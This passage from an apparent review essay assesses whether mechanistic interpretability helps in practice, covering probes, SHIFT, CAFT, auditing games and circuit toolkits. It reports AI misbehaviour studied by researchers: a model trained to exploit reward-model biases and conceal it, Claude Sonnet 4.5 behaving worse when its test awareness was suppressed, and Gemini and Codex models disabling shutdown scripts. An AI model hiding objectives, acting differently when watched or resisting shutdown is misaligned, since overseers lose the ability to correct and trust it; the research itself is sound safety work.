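Basu and colleagues report no control for this, but the source of the cases can't account for the whole result. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 1.8% of hazard–benign pairs in the wrong order. Physicians wrote both cases in 24% of the pairs. Even if every mistake fell among those pairs, the probe's AUROC on them would still be about 0.92. Only 6% of the pairs consist of two real messages, and the same calculation gives a minimum AUROC of about 0.70 for them. The real messages are the closest to actual use, and they include just 12 hazards.

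Much of the separation may come from the words in the message. At layer 0, before the model has done much processing, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964. It used activations averaged over all the tokens, which makes it similar to a word count. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) likewise found that early layers were enough to detect harmful requests with an AUROC of about 0.9. The later layers still helped in the triage study, where they halved the share of pairs in the wrong order. But a probe can pick up words like "overdose" without the model having inferred that the patient is in danger.

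A word-count classifier would have been a useful baseline, as it was in *AxBench*. Training the probe on physician-written cases and testing it on real messages would also have helped. *Latent Undertow* (2026) uses a similar check for a probe that detects malicious requests. The probe scored 99.8% on an ordinary test, and the paper also tests it by leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

The triage paper's experiments show that these four interventions corrected at most a minority of one kind of error in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is narrower than the title's claim that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors". The experiments also don't show that another method would have done better. The researchers tried an added safety instruction only on Steerling and did not try fine-tuning. They suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful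 cases to a person. This avoids the difficulty of steering, but the monitor would first have to work well in tests on real messages.

### How much of this concerns circuits

*AxBench*, the DeepMind study and the triage study all tested features or directions, and none traced a circuit. Their results are still relevant to circuits built from learned features, because any useful information an SAE discards will also be missing from the circuit. They are less relevant to circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, which don't depend on an SAE.

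Few studies directly compare a circuit-based change with an ordinary alternative. Guo and colleagues' unlearning experiments come close, because fine-tuning the whole model was one of their baselines. But in the experiments on athletes, where their edits were more robust, they used probes to choose which layers to edit. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of knowing what each part of the model does than for any method of circuit discovery.

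In the clearest test of a traced circuit, Marks and colleagues removed a bias from a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a clue. They inspected the features in its circuit and removed the ones they judged to represent gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists this study among several promising results that each cover a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

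Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks the method could be useful when nobody has labelled examples that separate the unwanted clue from the right one. With gender, a person can list the words to delete, but it would be much harder to list the words that distinguish a model giving its own best answer from one giving the answer it expects a person to believe. Someone replying in the same discussion questioned whether the problem would arise in practice, since the effort needed to interpret the model could go into creating the missing examples.

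## Reported uses in training and auditing models

The profession classifier is one of the few cases where researchers traced a circuit, changed the model because of what they found, and measured the result. Most other reported uses involve a feature, a direction or a probe. Some of these reports come from developers describing their own products.

Such reports are weak evidence of how often interpretability helps, because people seldom write up failed attempts. If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their successful examples are a relatively small part of the literature. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit those papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even when a finding leads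 to a real success, people might have done the same thing without it, and a case report can rarely rule that out.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted to remove an unwanted clue from a classifier without collecting new labelled examples. The classifier, built on the smallest Pythia model, read short biographies and had to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could get every label right by detecting gender alone. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

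1. Find the sparse feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It contained 67 features.
2. Inspect each feature by hand. The researchers looked at texts where it was active and at words whose probability changed when they removed it, then judged whether it was relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

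The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so a perfect profession classifier's predictions would match gender only half of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
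| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used balanced labels. It also did better than the concept bottleneck probe, which classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts. Features chosen by human judgement worked about as well overall as features chosen using balanced labels, and better for the worst-performing group.

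The comparison with neurons is less informative, because removing 55 neurons is probably a much smaller change than removing 55 features. In the same paper's experiments on subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The researchers also knew that gender was the unwanted clue, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for.

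SHIFT needed only a ranked list of the features that affected the classifier, not a circuit. The researchers judged each feature separately, and no step of the method uses the connections between features.

### Changing what a model learns from the same data

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts from the activations while fine-tuning is under way. For an activation h and a single unwanted direction u of length 1, the removal is

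new activation = h − (h · u)u

A made-up example shows how this can change what a model learns. Suppose a classifier's score is w₁ × gender + w₂ × profession, where each clue is +1 or −1 and the two are always equal in training. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally. For a female professor the clues have opposite values, so the score is zero, which favours neither profession. If the gender clue is missing during training, changing w₁ has no effect on the score, so w₁ stays at zero and only w₂ grows. The classifier then gets her profession right, even though the training examples and labels were the same.

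The interpretability team at Google DeepMind lists CAFT and preventative steering among the notable attempts to use a model's internals to influence training. Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted concept during training and leaves it out when the model is in use. Like CAFT, it is meant to make training favour a different solution. Both methods need only one or more directions that represent the concept, not a circuit.

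The team warns that enough pressure from training will break any intervention of this kind. In the example, if a second direction also carried information about gender, the model could learn to use that one instead. The team is most optimistic about cases where a model could learn either of two solutions and needs only a nudge towards one.

The main alternative is better data, which Google DeepMind's team calls an extremely strong baseline. Adding some female professors and male nurses to the training set would solve the classifier's problem directly. To use internals in this way, developers would also have to change their standard training systems, so the benefit would need to be large. The methods are easier to justify when the right data is hard to produce, as with a model that behaves well in training but not in real use.

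### Looking for a hidden objective

An audit is a harder test of interpretability, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise from earlier that year in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The organisers had trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a second network, often used in training language models, that scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer.

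The organisers had put the objective in the model, so they could tell whether a team had found it. It is harder to tell what access to the model's internals contributed. A team could find the objective by questioning the model or reading its training data, so a team that used internals might have succeeded without them. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

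Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication of the model, along with datasets, so outsiders can try their own auditing methods on it. They say the original model was useful for evaluating such methods, which supports its use as a testbed but isn't evidence that any particular method works.

*AuditBench* (2026) is designed to measure how much each tool helps. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. Some tools only change how the agent prompts the model or samples its answers. Others give it access to the model's internals through sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. Because the same agent can work with each set, differences in its success are better evidence about the tools than the results of a contest between human teams would be. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors find or change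 features and directions, so good results with them would not show that auditors need circuits.

A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Google DeepMind's team looked for behaviours that arose in ordinary training by having language models grade transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning. The grading revealed signs of evaluation awareness and unusual expressions of emotion. Internal methods have to outperform alternatives like this one, which needs only the text of the transcripts.

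### Testing a model before release

The same concern about evaluations led Anthropic to analyse Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations during a safety audit, one of the best-known uses of internals in a commercial model. Because of this analysis, Orgad and colleagues count the model's 2025 system card, the developer's own report on its abilities and safety tests, among their examples of well-validated actions. Google DeepMind's team points to one part of the work, in which steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

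A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. If evaluators find a direction in the model's activations linked to this recognition, and can weaken the recognition by changing the activations, they can repeat the test and see whether the behaviour gets worse. They don't need to find a circuit, because the repeated test doesn't depend on knowing how the model recognises that it is being tested.

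The result of such a test can have more than one explanation. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests normally and 5% after steering. Its awareness of the test may have been keeping the rate low, but the steering may also have damaged its ability to recognise harmful requests. If steering with random directions of the same strength also raised the rate to 5%, the result would not be evidence that awareness had made a difference.

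An alternative to steering is to write more realistic tests. Google DeepMind's team expects this to help for a while and then fail as models learn to recognise that they are being tested. The team values steering mainly because its weaknesses differ from those of realistic tests, so evaluators could use both.

Outsiders can check only part of a developer's account. Most of these methods need a model's weights and activations, and Orgad and colleagues note that the most powerful models are often proprietary. People outside Anthropic can question Claude and compare its answers with the card, or try the same kind of steering on an open model, but they cannot repeat the steering on Claude. They also cannot tell from Claude's behaviour whether the internal analysis affected the decision to release it, or whether ordinary tests would have led to the same decision.

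### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability can also influence the design of new models. Orgad and colleagues say that research on induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a state-space model that processes text without attention. State-space models read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In earlier ones, the rule for updating the memory was the same for every token, so the model had no good way to store an important word and ignore the filler around it.

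Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the current token. In a simplified version with one number as the memory, the update is

new memory = e^(−Δ) × old memory + (1 − e^(−Δ)) × input

where the model computes Δ from the token. If the memory is 5 and the input is 9, a Δ of 0 leaves the memory at 5, and a Δ of 3 changes it to about 8.8. The model can therefore keep what it has or replace it, depending on what it reads.

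The *Mamba* paper partly supports the claim about induction heads. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks. One is named after induction heads and requires the model to recall what followed an earlier token. They cite the research that proposed that induction heads explain most of language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The other task, selective copying, requires the model to remember some tokens and skip others, and it motivates the same change without referring to induction heads. They also relate the exact form of Δ to the gates in older recurrent networks.

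So they took a target task from the research but did not copy the circuit. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) later found that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges, which suggests that it performs induction differently.

An earlier architecture, H3, is a clearer example. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested existing state-space models on the induction task and on associative recall, in which a model sees several pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens at different positions. They then designed a layer with a part for each ability. Mamba's design builds on H3, and Dao worked on both.

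| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The task scores come from two-layer models and the perplexities from 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. H3 closed most of the gap with attention on ordinary text. In this case, a finding led to a design decision, and the resulting design performed better than the existing alternatives in tests.

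The two tasks are only a rough guide to performance on real text. S4D did better than gated state spaces on both but had a higher perplexity. H3's advantage also nearly disappeared when each model was given two attention layers, which lowered the perplexity to 19.6 with H3 and 19.8 with gated state spaces. Since Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a separate source, they might have found the same weakness without any research on induction heads.

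### Compressing and fine-tuning models with circuits

CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, tries more directly to put circuits to practical use. It passes the importance scores from a circuit search to seven application modules. Three prune a model, store parts of it at lower numerical precision, and fine-tune selected weights. The other four edit facts, steer activations, repair a pruned model with a small adapter, and use probes to flag likely hallucinations. The paper evaluates only the first three, mostly with a single random seed.

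In the pruning test, the researchers used different methods to decide which 30% of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to remove, then tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The original model answered 75.5% correctly and had a perplexity of 11 on Wikipedia text. The accuracies below are calculated from the share of that 75.5% score each pruned model kept.

| How the parts to remove were chosen | Based on a circuit search? | Accuracy after pruning | Perplexity |
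|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss) | No | 78% | 94 |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | Yes | 74% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 70% | 56 |
| EAP | Yes | 65% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 43% | 36 |
| Random | No | 39% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T (splits activations by relevance) | Yes | 38% | 1,407 |
| Size of the weights | No | 38% | 3,335 |

The best circuit method came close to Taylor, an established pruning method that doesn't use a circuit, but did not beat it. Pruning with EAP-IG, the toolkit's recommended method for finding circuits, left a model that scored below chance on the task used to guide the pruning. That model also had the lowest perplexity of any pruned model, so it still handled ordinary text comparatively well.

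Faithfulness would have been a poor way to choose between the methods. Across ten of them, those whose circuits scored higher in patching tests tended to keep less of the model's accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model on one task, and the correlation changed sign between tasks in the researchers' wider experiments, but it shows that a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to which parts of a model can be removed.

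A safety example from the same paper shows that the conclusion can depend heavily on the test. The researchers found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model, and it recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour in a patching test. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model favoured complying with the harmful requests. Someone who compressed the model to that circuit, intending to preserve the refusal behaviour, could therefore have removed it.

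The results for numerical precision were weaker. The researchers stored most weights with only 3 bits and used circuit scores to choose which parts of the model to keep at higher precision. This did not do significantly worse than treating all parts alike, but that does not show that the circuits helped. Accuracy tended to be higher for methods whose circuits scored well under ablation (a correlation of 0.73), but this correlation is based on only nine methods.

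Seth and colleagues fine-tuned only the 30% of weights that a circuit search ranked highest, and compared this with fine-tuning a random 30% and all the weights, using the same 500 training examples. With IBCircuit's ranking, accuracy on BoolQ was 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for the random choice and 67.7% for full fine-tuning. The lead over the random choice was nine of the 300 test questions, and across 16 combinations of method and model the average difference was −0.1 percentage points.

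Updating only 30% of the weights protected the rest of the model, whether the researchers chose those weights using a circuit or at random. Perplexity stayed between 11.6 and 14.1, compared with 14.2 to 22.0 when they updated all the weights. Without the random selection for comparison, IBCircuit's result would have looked like a success for circuits, because it had higher accuracy and lower perplexity than full fine-tuning.

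## Arguments over whether usefulness is the right test

Using a circuit search to choose which weights to fine-tune worked no better, on average, than choosing them at random. Researchers disagree about whether results like this should count against circuit research. Some want to judge interpretability by what people can do with its findings, while others think understanding is worth pursuing before anyone knows its use. Some critics doubt that a mechanistic understanding of large models is possible.

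### Grading research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want actionability to become a core standard for interpretability research, and they grade it on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers state what someone should do with their findings. Saying the work "could inform safety research" ranks near the bottom, and exact instructions rank at the top. Validation is how well anyone has tested the proposed action. A high validation score requires evidence of a benefit outside interpretability research.

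On this map, Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit and Conmy and colleagues' ACDC search are low on both scales. Meng and colleagues' fact editing is high on both, as is a study by Schut and colleagues that extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In a companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), Orgad and colleagues say that most existing work is low on both.

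When a finding leads someone to change a model, they would compare the result with prompting and fine-tuning, and they add three further criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** Changing the component has the predicted effect. Someone who has found the comparison step in a model that sorts lists should be able to make it swap two chosen items.
- **Generalisation.** The finding holds for new inputs, random seeds and model sizes, without anyone having to discover it again.
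- **Specificity.** The component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do, and changing it leaves other behaviour alone. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone but not the facts.

A circuit could meet all three of these criteria and still be less useful than a one-line prompt. The criteria mostly test whether a finding is correct, while the comparison with prompting tests whether it is worth using. A single grade for actionability can make it unclear which of these a study has shown.

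### What citations and reviewers can show

Orgad and colleagues rely on *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) for their evidence that the field has had little practical impact. That study is more favourable to the field than their summary of it, although Mosbach and his co-author Mor Geva worked on both papers.

Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, consisting of papers published at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, their references, and the papers citing them. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. When the researchers examined individual papers, they found many new methods based on interpretability findings, but the most influential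 papers from other subfields cited such findings without depending on them.

They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Only 6.5% said it had no effect on their work. It seemed least relevant to engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

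These figures provide little evidence about circuits, because Mosbach and colleagues counted any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, and their data ends soon after the first language-model circuits appeared. A citation doesn't show that anyone used the finding, and survey respondents could only guess how the field would have developed without the research. The researchers advertised the survey partly through their own networks, which may have attracted people who already valued the subject. Yet respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

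The other figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one objection was enough to count a paper. If every paper had three independent reviewers, each with an 8% chance of objecting, about 22% of papers would be counted. Reviewers didn't necessarily find the other 78% actionable, since they may not have raised the issue. The workshop's theme probably attracted unusually practical papers and made reviewers stricter, so the figure can't be applied to the whole field.

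### Why one team gave up on full reverse-engineering

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his team explain why they no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. They mainly want artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to turn out well. They now choose a goal that would help with this, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models.

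Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering the model away from recognising that it was being tested raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. Their best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

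The team gives two kinds of reason for the change. The first is that models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how they are rewarded. The second is that reverse-engineering has disappointed the team, partly because of self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It now thinks it learned far more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful requests.

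They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its internals.

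Google DeepMind's team thinks reverse-engineering should continue as one of several approaches that might succeed, but wants more researchers to move towards practical problems. It holds projects on tiny models to a higher standard, because they may reveal quirks that don't occur in advanced systems. These models include GPT-2 small, in which researchers found many of the best-known circuits.

### The case for complete explanations

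Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He still wants to understand networks fully, though he accepts that this may be impossible. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, whereas a debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

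Gao argues that progress toward this aim can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written description and check whether the model still performs as well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. He says that every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and work up.

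As evidence of progress, he compares the indirect-object circuit, which used 26 heads with 64 channels each (1,664 channels in total), with his team's circuits, which explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team's circuits also passed a slightly stricter ablation test, which used averages over all the training text instead of the task's own prompts. But, as he acknowledges, his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models have become easier to explain. He thinks the methods could be extended to ordinary models.

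### The case for curiosity

Bau also replied to Nanda's team in his talk *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He divides his laboratory's research into detecting deception in models, helping people learn from AI, and studying what thinking is. He considers the second the most important, but in the talk he defends the third.

His example is Galileo, who built a telescope with lenses of Venetian glass, a material already used for spectacles. He used it to show Venice's senators ships far out at sea, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and found evidence that changed how people saw the universe.

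A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the story. This brings him closer to Nanda's team, which also values curiosity but aims to look for a practical test of the results after about two weeks. They still disagree, because Bau thinks a question can be worth pursuing even when nobody has found such a test.

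### Is the mechanistic aim itself a mistake?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the goal of explaining models mechanistically. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

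The argument about size is strongest against an explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a circuit, which explains only one behaviour, because a short rule can cover many cases. For example, "add the two numbers" covers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. However, the model may not use the short rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for one pair of final digits, so an account of its arithmetic would be longer than the rule. The point about rare cases is also good, since the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs despite its high average score.

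Complexity alone doesn't rule out mechanisms. Biologists explained how the heart pumps blood without starting from subatomic particles. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to borrow life scientists' strategies for working out how living systems are organised. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard this sort of claim as an unproven assumption. Whether researchers can extract an explanation may depend on the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues' method explained Haiku's answer about Dallas well, but it was much less helpful on most other prompts.

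Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the returns from interpretability have been close to zero. One of their examples is the months of work on Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit, an account that explained less of the model's behaviour when the question format changed. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), responds by citing successes such as the induction-head research behind H3. Both sides chose their examples, and neither reports what share of attempted projects succeeded.

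Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Sonnet 4.5 was steered in much the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore agree with Nanda's team about much of the practical work, but they would plan on the assumption that reverse-engineering will fail, while the team still sees a place for it.

### Whether understanding has to come first

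The Sonnet and Gemini examples show that people can change a model's behaviour without a full explanation of it. Gao worries that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Guo and colleagues' unlearning experiments partly support him, because edits to the layers that look up facts were harder to reverse. But they needed only a rough idea of what the layers did, so their result fits the case for partial understanding just as well.

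Partial understanding is least adequate for showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Failing to find a deceptive circuit proves little if most of the model remains unexplained. Orgad and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved. It seems to be the best reason to pursue complete explanations, but a commenter on Gao's post argues that it is also where they are least attainable. To be certain of even one answer, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make even an approximate argument difficult.

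Another commenter replies that practical methods have less potential. If developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they may teach it to hide whatever triggers the signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would show more clearly what to fix. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it depends on methods that nobody has yet made work on a large model.

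### Whether early usefulness predicts later usefulness

Orgad and colleagues' own map contains a counterexample, an idea for which an early grade would have been a poor guide to what it made possible. They give a low grade on both scales to Geva and colleagues' 2021 work, which described MLP blocks as key-value memories, but say the idea helped to motivate later model editing, including Meng and colleagues' method, which they grade highly. Bau, who co-wrote the paper on that method, lists it as an example of curiosity-led science.

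In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter makes a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Such examples can't show how often curiosity leads to useful results, because people remember the successes. Nanda's team concedes that it may miss some breakthroughs, but thinks researchers more often spend too long on unproductive ideas.

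Whether to stop projects that fail an early check depends on how well the check identifies the important ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 projects would eventually matter. If a check keeps 4 of those 5 and 19 of the other 95, the share of important projects rises from 5% to 17%, but one important project is lost. That could be worthwhile, unless the lost project was worth more than the other four together. If the check is no better than chance, the share stays at 5% and stopping projects early only saves time. Neither side has measured how well such checks work for interpretability, so their disagreement rests mostly on judgement and on how soon they expect AGI.

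### Whether results carry over to future models

Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, and he thinks a method is more likely to keep working after that change if researchers know why it works. Nanda's team suspects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will resemble today's language models. The team expects most findings about a particular model to matter less than learning which methods work. It adds that anyone who expects a radical change should be less hopeful about almost all experimental safety research.

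Practical results don't always carry over, even between current models. The clearer prompt always stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but it did not always stop some of OpenAI's Codex coding models. Explanations don't always carry over either, as the Chinchilla study found when the answer format changed.

Proxy tasks may also become misleading with future models. A lie detector could score perfectly by recognising explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", but miss lies from a model that never writes them. Nanda's team gives this example and recommends repeatedly testing how a proxy might fail. Gao, whose models are small, accepts that sparse training may never scale to the most advanced systems, but hopes that the patterns it reveals will recur in them.

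### When a useful result supports an explanation

Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really works. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the success would have been if the explanation were wrong. Suppose that an edit always works at the layer that stores a fact and works 96% of the time at other layers. That rate is similar to ROME's average scores at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried. A successful edit would then multiply the odds that the chosen layer stores the fact by only 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04.

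Replacing Texas features with California ones in Haiku has no practical use, but it is much better evidence for an explanation than the edit, which changes what the model says about a fact. If Haiku had only a 5% chance of answering "Sacramento" when the explanation was wrong, that answer multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by up to 20.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind allows for this by counting a correct, falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. That removes much of its disagreement with Gao, who also wants explanations to pass demanding tests, but they still disagree about what the tests should measure. Nanda's team prefers predictions about behaviour to claims stated only in terms of features. It would test, for example, whether steering makes a model more likely to blackmail someone. Gao wants to measure how completely an explanation accounts for the model's internal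 workings, because a method can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Nanda's team recognises the same risk in the Sonnet audit, where the steering direction might have introduced misaligned behaviour as well as suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested, though the team doubts that this happened.

An explanation can also be correct but have no immediate use. For example, researchers found a direction in Llama that indicates a minus sign but not whether the sign is right. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, warns that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods at changing behaviour, work will survive by meeting that standard, whether or not it explains anything. Orgad and colleagues leave room for exploratory work, but a reviewer who applied only their comparison with prompting would reject the Llama finding, even though it would at least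 show researchers that they need to look for a signal that separates wrong minus signs from right ones.
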